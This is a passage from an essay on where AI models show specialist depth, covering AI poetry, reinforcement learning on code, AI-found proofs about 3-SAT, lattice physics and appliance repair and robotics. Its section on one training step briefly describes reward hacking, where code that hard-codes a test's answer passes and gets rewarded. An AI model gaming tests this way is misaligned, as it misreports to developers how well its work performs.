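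Tohar and colleagues struggled to get GPT-4 to keep to rhyme and metre in Hebrew, and thought that predicting one word at a time might prevent the planning this requires. Holyoak describes research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that counts against this explanation. Inside the model, features for possible rhymes became active at the start of a line, before it had written the words leading up to the rhyme.

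Training is a more likely cause of the blandness. In *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, a collection of models' attempts to continue a William Empson poem, the writer Gwern argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback ruined models' creative writing for a few years. Porter and Machery's results make this plausible, because if raters have the same tastes as the readers in that study, rewarding what raters like will produce simple, cheerful poems in quatrains. Using models as judges may not fix this, since in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), model judges failed to penalise metrical faults that human experts considered significant.

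AI poems don't have to be bland, though. Gwern produced *Craneyard* in April 2026 through an elaborate process of AI drafting. The poem addresses a port's cranes as dinosaurs wading through fog, and it is much stranger than anything in GPT-5's 18 lines.

### Does a poem need a life behind it?

Holyoak thinks that even a much better AI poem would lack something. He compares a shoe with a footprint. Anything that protects a foot in the right way is a shoe, but a mark is a footprint only if a foot made it. If art is partly an expression of someone's experience, then a poem by a system with no experience is a fake, however good it looks. In 1949, the neuroscientist Geoffrey Jefferson similarly demanded that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt".

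The usual reply is that a poem is judged as text, so a reader can be moved by it no matter who wrote it. Smithsonian magazine reports that Lasky took this view of the readers who liked the imitations in Porter and Machery's experiment. Lasky was glad they had enjoyed a poem and did not mind who had written it.

Part of the disagreement is about whether experience makes the text better, which blind reading can help to answer. Holyoak's sea grass and the stare of his newborn son came from his life, and they make his poem more particular than GPT-5's. However, he found the image of "last year's first snowflake" by looking for a rhyme in a dictionary, and it never snows where he lives. Robert Browning wrote "My Last Duchess" in the voice of a duke who implies he had his wife killed, although Browning had never murdered anyone. Trained writers also preferred the fine-tuned models' text, although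 the models had no experiences of their own and had learned about other people's only at second hand.

Someone could accept all this and still think that a poem's origin matters even when the words are the same. No blind test could refute that view, and the disclosure experiments suggest that many readers partly agree with it. The view is most convincing for poems that serve as testimony. If Wilfred Owen turned out never to have been near a trench, we would have reason to value his war poems differently. But that is about what a poem means to us, and the text is better evidence of how well a person or a model can write.

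### The standard for a polymath

Before crediting a chemist with a command of poetry, we would expect them to have written poems that other poets thought worth having, because depth is judged against specialists. It would not be enough for the poems to pass as human work or to please people who read a poem or two a year. This standard is a modest version of adding something new to the art, since it does not require founding a movement, which very few poets do.

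Imitation contests are a poor test of this, because they reward resemblance to an existing author, and fine-tuning requires books that author has already written. Some critics think models can only recombine what they have read. The Common Reader's *Will AI have a taste all of its own?* quotes the literary scholar Hollis Robbins's 2023 version of this claim, that models copy slang but cannot invent it. Judges could also overlook originality. One of Richards's students called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read.

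*Craneyard* and the Hebrew collection come closest to the standard for a polymath, but in both cases people did a lot of the work by criticising drafts, setting constraints and deciding what to keep. Although human poets also have teachers and editors, we would expect a polymath to be able to write a good poem afterwards without relying on someone else's taste. The models in the blind tests, up to GPT-5.2, are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may write better poems unaided.

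## Code and physics: depth where answers can be checked

Code is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because developers can check a program by running it on inputs for which they already know the right outputs. They can do this as often as they like without paying a rater, and the resulting reward is fast and fairly hard to dispute. A poem, by contrast, needs a reader to judge it, and training models to please ordinary readers may have made their poems worse.

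### One step of training

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the training system has two tests. The function must return 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2.

The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. One attempt forgets to sort the list and returns 1 on the first test. Five sort it correctly but take the upper of the two middle numbers when the list has an even length, so they return 3 on the second test. Two attempts pass both tests. Each of these gets a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, which makes the average reward 0.25. In one common method, the system then compares each attempt with the group:

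advantage = reward − average reward of the group

The passing attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the passing attempts slightly more likely and those in the failing ones slightly less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Then the system moves on to another task.

Nobody has shown the model a correct solution. In pretraining, it could only learn to predict programs that people had written, but here it can learn from a program that nobody has written before. A pointless comment in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the line that averages the two middle numbers, but most of this noise cancels out over many tasks.

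If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight pass. When each attempt has a chance p of passing, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

That is about 90% when p is 25%, but only 8% when p is 1%. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can sometimes do, and harder ones as it improves.

A test also covers only the cases its writer thought of. A function that returned 2 whenever it received the list 3, 1, 2 would pass the first test without computing anything, and reinforcement learning would reward it. Developers can hide the tests and add more of them, but it is hard to write a test for whether code is easy to read or whether a colleague can change it next year.

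### How long a task can be

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In November 2025, METR put this at 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The leading models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is too low for late 2026. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required, and at 80% the same model's horizon was 27 minutes.

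If Opus 4.5 made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or about 93 minutes. The measured figure was much shorter, so the model must have failed at a fair number of short tasks while completing some very long ones, which is the same jagged profile within a single profession. The measurement is also rough. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20, partly because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

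Most of these tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but programmers usually work inside a large body of existing code with its own conventions, many of them unwritten. METR asked the maintainers of several open-source projects to review code from 2024 and 2025 models that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Newer models probably do better, but software engineering was still a weak point for GPT-6.2 Astra in the tests by Kan and colleagues.

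Size is part of the difficulty. At ten tokens a line, ten million lines of code come to 100 million tokens, a hundred times the context window of DeepSeek-V4, so an agent has to search for the relevant files and read those. A new employee has to do this too, but knows where things are after six months, whereas a model with fixed weights has to rely on notes.

An agent can handle a large codebase much more easily when it can check its answer. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that an autonomous pipeline had found, validated and written patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take greater control of it. Trying the attack shows whether the flaw is real. Finding 948 such flaws in code that specialists have studied for decades is expert work. But the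 kernel's code is public and programmers have discussed it at length online, so language models are already familiar with it, and the result is weaker evidence that they could do the same with a company's private code.

### A formula with eight possible answers

A mathematical proof can show that a program works on every input, but passing a set of tests cannot. In October 2026, models from two companies produced a proof about 3-SAT, a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but whose solutions are easy to check.

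A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition offers up to three alternatives, and at least one of them must hold. For example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C) and (A or not B or not C)

The question is whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions at once. Three true-or-false variables have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, and each condition rules out exactly one. The first, for example, rules out making all three false. Four combinations remain, including A true, B false and C true, so the answer is yes. If we added conditions that ruled out those four, the answer would be no.

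Checking a proposed solution is quick, even with thousands of variables, because it takes only one pass through the list. Finding one seems to be much harder. With n variables, brute force tries all 2ⁿ combinations, while cleverer methods rule out many at a time. Before October 2026, the best running time for 3-SAT was about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a collection of open problems. The table shows roughly how long each method would take at a billion steps a second, ignoring smaller factors.

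| Variables | Brute force, 2ⁿ | Earlier record, 1.307ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 days | Under a millisecond |
| 100 | 40 trillion years | 7 minutes |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁴³ years | 6 million years |

The record is a large improvement, but its running time still grows exponentially with n. Since 1.307 is about 2^0.386, the running time is about 2^(0.386n). Researchers could hope to reduce the 0.386, but the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, would limit how far. It holds that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn).

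An algorithm that runs in time 2^o(n) would refute the hypothesis. The "o(n)" means an exponent that, as n grows, shrinks toward zero as a fraction of n. The square root of n, for example, is 10% of n when n is 100 and 1% when n is 10,000. Such an algorithm would matter to theorists because they had used the hypothesis to derive limits on how fast many other problems can be solved. One such result is that if the hypothesis held, no algorithm could find the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network in much less than exponential time.

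### What the model did and what people did

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a subexponential algorithm that also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether any exist. According to the paper's statement of origin, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million tokens of output and no human input. In ordinary English, that would be about ten million words, or almost six months' reading at four hours a day. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

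OpenAI announced its own proof on 26 October. The running time in its paper, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives it, is essentially

2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and about 0.06 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. Even if the unknown constant were 1, the exponent would not fall below the old record's 0.386n until n was around 2⁵⁶⁰, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The algorithm as written needs even larger inputs. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* uses the paper's own settings to show that the version in the main text tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A faster version in an appendix does the same below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables. No computer could hold an input large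 enough for either version to do anything else.

The discovery therefore has no direct practical use, but it shows what is possible, which matters to people who work on computational complexity. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, and the specialists who tried to understand its limits included the two people who proposed it. Two companies' models refuted it within days of each other, independently by Anthropic's account, which makes a lucky accident less likely. The timing may also mean that the necessary ideas were easier to find than anyone had thought.

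Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. An author therefore cannot skip obvious steps. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow describes a classic proof that needs nᵏ/2ⁿ to be less than 1. A human author would only say that this is true for all large n, but a Lean proof has to deal separately with the cases where it fails, which for k = 2 are n = 2, 3 and 4. Fortnow also found it very complicated to formalise a step so obvious that he had left it out of his own account of the proof.

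Lean can't check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. A model could give a flawless proof of a theorem that differs from the exponential time hypothesis in some small definition. Someone has to read the statement, which takes much less time than reading the proof. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker running time that still refutes the hypothesis.

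### Being right and being understood

The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as primarily AI-generated text and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". This would be an odd label for a human proof, whose author normally understands all of it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow gives an example of checking a proof without understanding it. As a graduate student, he spent many hours checking every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none to offer.

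People supplied much of the understanding afterwards. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to study them. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to help. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted simpler proofs. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. In a statement about AI, reprinted in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), they say they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore definitions and turn sketches into proofs, but they credit themselves with the main ideas.

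The models' badly written proofs seem to count only partly against them as specialists, who should be able to explain a result as well as find it. Fortnow points out that human mathematicians also publish badly written proofs, especially at first, and that it is normal for other people to simplify them. He also thinks Claude writes up proofs better than the unreleased OpenAI model does.

Despite the refutation, the other limits that theorists derived from the hypothesis may still be true, although they need new arguments. The algorithm also does not speed up every hard problem. One can translate the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, into 3-SAT, but the translation adds variables. If 1,000 cities became a million variables, the new algorithm's exponent would be 10,000 even if it were only 1% of the number of variables, while the best direct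 method has an exponent of about 1,000. Computational Complexity gives this as the reason the result offers nothing new for such problems. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, remains open.

The models also fail often. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that when OpenAI released proofs of 372 open problems in early October, its model had solved less than 10% of the problems it received. That would still be an astonishing rate for any person working on open research problems. Later successes include proofs of the generalised Riemann hypothesis and of Valiant's conjecture in algebraic complexity, which Aaronson (2026) discusses in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

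In 2022 Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that less than five years later models were finding the proofs themselves. He no longer tries to predict what they will prove next, though he still expects P versus NP to need techniques that AI won't invent on its own.

### Putting the Standard Model on a grid

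Much of theoretical physics consists of mathematics, so some of this ability should carry over. An early example is a February 2026 preprint on gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. For small numbers of gluons, physicists had worked out by hand a set of amplitudes, which determine how likely particles are to scatter in a given way. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their complicated expressions and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved. The physicists could check the formula against the cases they had already calculated and against general rules that any such amplitude must obey.

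A more ambitious result followed in October. Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, worked with GPT-6 Astra on a problem about the Standard Model. This theory describes the known elementary particles and every fundamental force except gravity. Physicists usually calculate with it by treating the interactions between particles as small corrections. This works extremely well for electrons and light, because each correction is much smaller than the one before. But this method can't explain the mass of the proton, which comes mostly from the motion and interactions of the quarks and gluons inside it. An exact definition of the theory would not depend on the corrections being small. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model With Help From* (2026) says the theory has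 lacked one for more than fifty years.

The usual way to do without small corrections is to replace space and time with a grid of points. On a grid with spacing a, the simplest version of the equation for a massless particle replaces its momentum p with

sin(pa) / a

When p is small, sin(pa)/a is almost exactly p, as it should be. But the sine is also zero when p = π/a, so the grid contains an unwanted second particle. Near that point the curve slopes down instead of up, so the second particle travels in the opposite direction for a given small change in momentum. In one dimension of space, this means it has the opposite handedness. The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, so a grid that adds a right-handed particle for every left-handed one describes the wrong theory.

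In the 1990s Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to keep only the left-handed particles. Calculations of this kind involve complex numbers, which have a size and an angle, or phase. Their method fixed the size but not the phase. How to specify the phase for the full Standard Model, consistently for every possible arrangement of the force fields, remained an open problem for more than 25 years.

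Craig had a strategy for this but could not prove that it worked in every required case. Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, Craig's own account, calls the result a "candidate" definition. *GPT-6 Astra y la definición candidata del modelo estándar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that three specialists in lattice theory reviewed the preprint, but the result has not yet been confirmed.

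The human contributed more here than in the 3-SAT proof, and the outcome is less certain. Craig chose the problem and the approach, and Astra did the part he had been stuck on. We would call a human collaborator who could do that a strong specialist, though not necessarily the project's leader. Craig has a connection to the company whose model he praises, which is some reason to wait for other physicists' opinions. But he is quite specific about what the model did, and he credits himself with the original strategy.

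### What calculation can't settle

A pendulum takes 2π√(L/g) to swing back and forth, where L is its length and g is the strength of gravity. You can confirm with algebra that this comes out in seconds. If a model left out the 2π, the units would still be right, but a simulation of a one-metre pendulum would show a swing of 2.0 seconds instead of the 0.3 that the faulty formula gives. Neither check would reveal that a real pendulum has a rusty hinge, which you could discover only by watching it swing.

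Physics research also combines questions that can be checked by calculation with questions that need observation and judgement. A physicist can check a new formula by seeing whether it reduces to known results in simple cases, and can check an approximation by running a simulation that doesn't use it. Neither check shows whether the theory describes nature. A proof assistant could verify every line of a derivation from Newton's law of gravity, but Mercury's orbit would still turn 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicts. Astronomers found this discrepancy through observation, and Einstein used his judgement to decide what to change in the theory.

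Chang (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, a Russian translation of a New York Times article, reports that AI has revolutionised parts of mathematics but that physics is different. The translation's headline makes the stronger claim that AI is powerless in physics, which is hard to reconcile with Craig's experience. It is more accurate to say that models can do much of physicists' mathematics but can't speed up the experiments that test their theories. A training system can run a program in a second, whereas testing a theory with a particle accelerator may take years, which is far too slow to provide a reward for training.

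The physics benchmark CritPt contains 71 problems modelled on small research projects. A computer can mark the final answers, which are typically numbers, formulas or short programs. When the benchmark came out in 2025, GPT-5 solved about one problem in twenty, or one in ten if it could run code. Later models have scored much higher. A perfect score would show real depth in theoretical calculation, but the benchmark's designers had already chosen the questions and made sure that each had a definite answer. In a laboratory, a physicist may spend months finding out whether a strange signal is a discovery or an equipment fault.

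### Does checking explain the depth?

On the whole, models show more depth where their answers can be checked. They have reached or passed specialist level in short, well-specified programming tasks, in finding some kinds of security flaws and in proving theorems. They are close to that level in theoretical physics when an expert directs the work. They are less dependable at fitting code into a large private system, and the cases here offer no comparable evidence about designing or interpreting experiments.

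Being able to check answers helps in training a model, as with the median function, and also in using it. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt. In a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%, and a proof checker will pick it out. A thousand poems might also include an excellent one, but somebody has to find it, and another model used as the judge may pick the wrong one. Checking also explains how OpenAI could fail at more than 90% of its open problems and still have hundreds of results to publish.

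Checkability can't fully explain where models do well. A computer can grade a count of coffee mugs as easily as it can run a test, yet leading models still make mistakes on simple visual tasks like that. A proof resolving P versus NP would be as checkable as the one about 3-SAT, but no model has found one. And fine-tuned models wrote prose that trained writers preferred to their peers' work, without any automatic check on its quality. A model also seems to need a suitable representation of the problem, and either enough good examples or some chance of finding a solution by luck.

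Another explanation is that developers put more effort into these subjects. The training mixture for Llama 3, for example, had a far larger share of mathematics and code than human writing does. This explanation is hard to separate from checkability, since developers have an obvious reason to put effort where they can measure progress. The argument also risks being circular, because depth is easiest to recognise where we can check it. A model with an original interpretation of the French Revolution might get less credit than it deserved. But historians and poets do recognise good work by their colleagues, if more slowly and with more arguments, and the blind tests of poetry and prose gave them a chance to recognise good work by models.

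Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of a specialist's work to check. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi posed a question, and their answer to it turned out to be wrong. The question was still very good because it connected dozens of problems that researchers had studied separately, but it took other people years of work to show that. When the reward arrives within seconds of an attempt, it is much easier to train a model to answer such a question than to ask one.

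## Practical repair: advice in words and work with hands

Repair has a clear test of success, since a dishwasher either drains or it doesn't. But this test happens in a kitchen and may take an hour, so developers can't run it millions of times as they can with code. The result also depends on the skill of whoever does the repair, who can fail with perfect advice or succeed with bad advice, so a model's advice and a robot's handiwork need separate tests.

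### A dishwasher that will not drain

Suppose someone opens the door after a cycle and finds dirty water in the bottom of the machine. The repair might go as follows.

| Step | In this case | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the symptom | Standing water, and a pump that hums or is silent | Text, once someone has looked and listened |
| Rank the causes | Blocked filter, blocked hose, jammed pump, dead pump | Text |
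| Test each cause | Inspect the filter, follow the hose, listen to the pump | Images and sound, plus hands to reach things |
| Open the machine | Cut the power, scoop out the water, take off the pump cover | Hands |
| Find the fault | Feel around the pump's blades for a piece of glass | Hands, sometimes helped by images |
| Replace the part | Unclip the old pump, seat the new one, check for leaks | Hands |

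Ranking the causes well means considering how long each check takes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the filter is to blame in 45% of cases and takes 5 minutes to check, the hose in 25% and 20 minutes, a jammed pump in 20% and 15 minutes, and a dead pump in 10% and an hour. If only one thing is wrong and the checks are reliable, the fastest order on average runs from the highest ratio of probability to time to the lowest. That puts the filter first and the jam second, ahead of the hose, even though the hose is more often to blame. The search then takes 26 minutes on average, compared with 76 if it starts with replacing the pump.

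A single observation can overturn this ranking. If a dead pump is silent 95% of the time, and the other faults leave it silent only 2% of the time, then silence raises the probability of a dead pump from 10% to 84%. A good adviser would therefore ask about the noise before recommending anything. A language model could do all of this reasoning in words, if the owner can answer the question.

### Testing the advice

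iFixit, a company that publishes repair guides and sells parts, launched an AI assistant called FixBot in December 2025, according to ETCentric's *iFixit’s AI-Powered FixBot Puts Expert Advice in Your Pocket* (2025). A faulty dishwasher is one of the uses mentioned in Gizmodo's *iFixit Made an AI Assistant to Help You Fix Your Gadgets*. As iFixit's *FixBot Pro* describes it, people can use chat, photos or voice to get help with finding the fault, choosing the part and following a guide. iFixit puts the number of supported products at more than 72,000, which is far more than any technician could know well.

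TrendWatching reports that FixBot looks up repair documents and that iFixit tests its answers against thousands of real repair questions. When someone needs a human expert, FixBot helps them write a detailed post for iFixit's forum. Some of the forum's contributors worry that FixBot will lead people to post fewer new questions. Fewer questions could eventually hurt FixBot too, because a forum is often where people first work out what goes wrong with a new machine.

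A company's own tests can't replace independent ones, and there are few good studies of repair advice. Two studies from 2026 are useful here, although neither covers dishwasher repair.

Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*, collected 991 questions from Reddit about phones, computers and lost data. Three technicians, each with over ten years' experience, wrote reference solutions, and three others checked them. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, answered the questions, and another language model marked the answers for correctness, completeness, practicality and safety. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but every model made substantial errors in diagnosing circuit boards, deciding what to do first and recovering data safely. Phone repair was the hardest field, and answers in Bangla were generally worse than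 answers in English.

Some of these errors were dangerous. Models had trouble with battery safety and often recommended risky recovery steps before the owner had secured the data. A failing hard drive may not survive many more hours of use, so a technician normally copies it first and works on the copy. Someone who follows the right steps in the wrong order can lose every photograph on the drive. Order also matters when repairing a dishwasher, where clearing the pump is good advice only after the power has been cut.

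Rahman and colleagues removed posts that relied on pictures without enough description and tidied the rest into self-contained questions, which made the task easier than helping a confused owner. The task was also harder in one way, because the models had to reply at once, whereas a technician would normally ask questions first. The models in the study are older than the best ones of late 2026.

McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026) did allow several attempts in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*. They simulated an espresso machine with nine possible faults and gave twelve models the readings from eight sensors. On each turn, the model named a fault, chose an action such as refilling the tank, and picked a sensor to read next. The game ended when the model named the right fault or had used ten turns. Guessing at random without repeating a wrong guess would take five turns on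 average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on its first attempt 61.1% of the time, compared with 11% for a blind guess. Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed the fewest turns, about 1.7 on average, and the newer Claude 5 Sonnet needed about 2.3. Two small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) did worse than blind guessing. They often ran out of turns, but this happened much less when McCabe and colleagues added a running list of the faults already tried and those remaining.

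The models easily found a broken heating element because the boiler was cold. They needed more than four attempts on average to identify limescale in the pipes, which required a longer chain of reasoning. Scale narrows the pipes, so less water flows and less coffee reaches the cup. A dishwasher that won't drain is more like the limescale problem, because several faults leave the same puddle.

Mistakes matter much more in a kitchen than in this game. The owner has no exact sensor readings and learns that a diagnosis is wrong only after paying for a new pump. McCabe and colleagues found that when a model gave different first diagnoses for the same readings, it took almost twice as long to find the fault. An owner could use this as a warning sign by asking an assistant the same question several times and calling a technician if the answers differ.

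A model's lack of hands should not count against its advice. We would still call a retired technician an expert if arthritis kept them from holding a screwdriver, and they could help a good deal by telephone. It is fair to hold a language model to the standard of that telephone advice, and on this evidence the models of early and mid 2026 fell short of it when mistakes had serious consequences. But the technician also learned from repairing hundreds of machines, and it is not obvious how much of that knowledge can be put into words.

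### Knowledge that is hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that a good deal of it could not. He summed up his idea of tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve this requires follows a simple law:

1/r = g × tan θ / v²

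Here r is the radius of the curve, g is the strength of gravity, θ is the angle of lean and v is the speed. At a lean of 5 degrees, a cyclist riding at 4 metres a second has to follow a curve with a radius of about 19 metres. At half that speed, the radius is less than 5 metres. A language model can derive this formula in seconds, but most cyclists have never seen it, and it would not help a child who was learning to ride.

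Dishwasher repair involves the same kind of knowledge. People can read in a guide that they should tighten a plastic screw until it is snug, but they learn what "snug" feels like by tightening screws, and perhaps by stripping a few. Rahman and colleagues point out that repairers commonly learn from watching others and from hands-on experience.

Some of what the manual leaves out can be put into words, however, so it isn't tacit in Polanyi's sense. The anthropologist Julian Orr followed photocopier technicians at work and found that they taught one another a great deal by telling stories about difficult machines. Repair forums are full of such stories. If the drain hose on a certain machine tends to split behind the left-hand panel, a language model can learn that from a forum as well as an apprentice can learn it from a colleague.

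Machines can also learn skills that nobody has put into words, if they get a different kind of data. The designer of a set of difficult robot tasks, interviewed for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both with only cameras. To train such robots, a person steers them through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. Tacit knowledge therefore doesn't seem to be permanently out of reach for machines, although a human apprentice would be expected to learn each task from far fewer demonstrations.

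### Brackets, dishes and light bulbs

Most robots have followed fixed programs or a human operator through narrow, repetitive tasks (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, are meant to be more flexible. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the latest version in November.

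Its most impressive result came from a proof of concept on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots sorted loose metal brackets into designated containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that the robots had to pick the brackets in the order the line needed them, and that the company did not disclose the number of trials, the time they took or the pace of the line.

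A 96% success rate is less reassuring when a job has many steps. If replacing a pump took 15 actions, and a robot got each one right 96% of the time and couldn't retry, it would complete 54% of its repairs. Real robots can often try again, which works well if they have dropped a bracket but not if they have snapped a clip.

A factory can also use the same brackets every day and arrange the lighting and containers to suit the robot. In a stranger's kitchen, the robot would have to pull out an unfamiliar machine without tearing the hose, then work with wet hands in a dark, narrow space. The nearest published results are for simpler actions. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates for Gemini Robotics 2.5 of 93% at closing a toolbox, 75% at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. For its predecessor, humanoid.guide's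 *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports 92% at unscrewing a light bulb and 36% at screwing one in. Taking something apart is usually easier than putting it back together, because the parts have to line up before they go in.

General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each of the ten tasks in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

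GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 episodes. It succeeded in all 30 episodes of three tasks, which were playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. On the remaining tasks it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes. In one of these, which involved moving a dish from a table to a dishwasher rack, all the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Robots that have this much trouble loading household appliances are probably some way from being able to repair them.

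Tests on real robots also show low success rates but rapid improvement. The robotics company XDOF had models control a pair of robot arms in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in XDOF's tests. How the model is connected to the robot matters a great deal too. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly but could do real tasks by supervising a trained controller.

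In another set of real-robot tests, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens, which might pay for a visit from a human technician. If the pace of progress since September held for a year, the best model would complete nine in ten, each taking three minutes and $12 worth of tokens. At the slower pace of the past two years, the success rate would reach only about a quarter. The faster forecast rests on three months of data, and most of the improvement in that period came from two models released within eight days of each other. It would be rash to rely on that forecast, or to assume that robots will still be this slow and expensive in 2028.

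### Why the abacus is easier than the dishes

Most adults would find the dish easier than the abacus. Skills that people find easy are often the hardest to give to machines, and vice versa. This is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noticed it in the 1980s, when computers could already play draughts fairly well but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around.

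Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' abilities to see, balance and grasp improved over hundreds of millions of years, and these skills now work so well that we hardly notice them. Arithmetic and formal logic are recent, and we do them slowly and with effort. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it requires.

Written repair instructions leave out much of the physical work. "Remove the filter" is one line in a manual, but doing it takes many small adjustments of the fingers. In Brodsky's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point by asking readers to imagine planning a holiday as a sequence of 800 million muscle activations. People plan at many levels at once, from booking a flight down to moving a finger, but write about only the upper ones. This may be another reason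 language models are weak at physical tasks, since their training text contains a great many plans but almost no descriptions of the muscle activations needed to carry them out.

Russell also questions whether the abstract skills are as easy as the paradox implies. Humanity took tens of thousands of years to get from images on the retina to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism. A language model can use those equations with apparent ease partly because people have already formed the concepts and written them down.

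The paradox describes the usual order of progress better than a limit on it. Astra fitted a part from a conveyor, a fiddly physical task, in ten out of ten attempts. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold improvement in the leading model's odds over three months.

### What a four-year-old has seen

The earlier comparison between a lifetime of reading and a model's training text counted only words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at a Paris summit in 2025 that including the senses makes a great difference. Brodsky reports him saying that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in as much data through sight as the largest language model has through text.

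In his talks, LeCun has estimated that the two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second. For the model, he assumes 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each. The sums are:

child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

model: 30,000,000,000,000 tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

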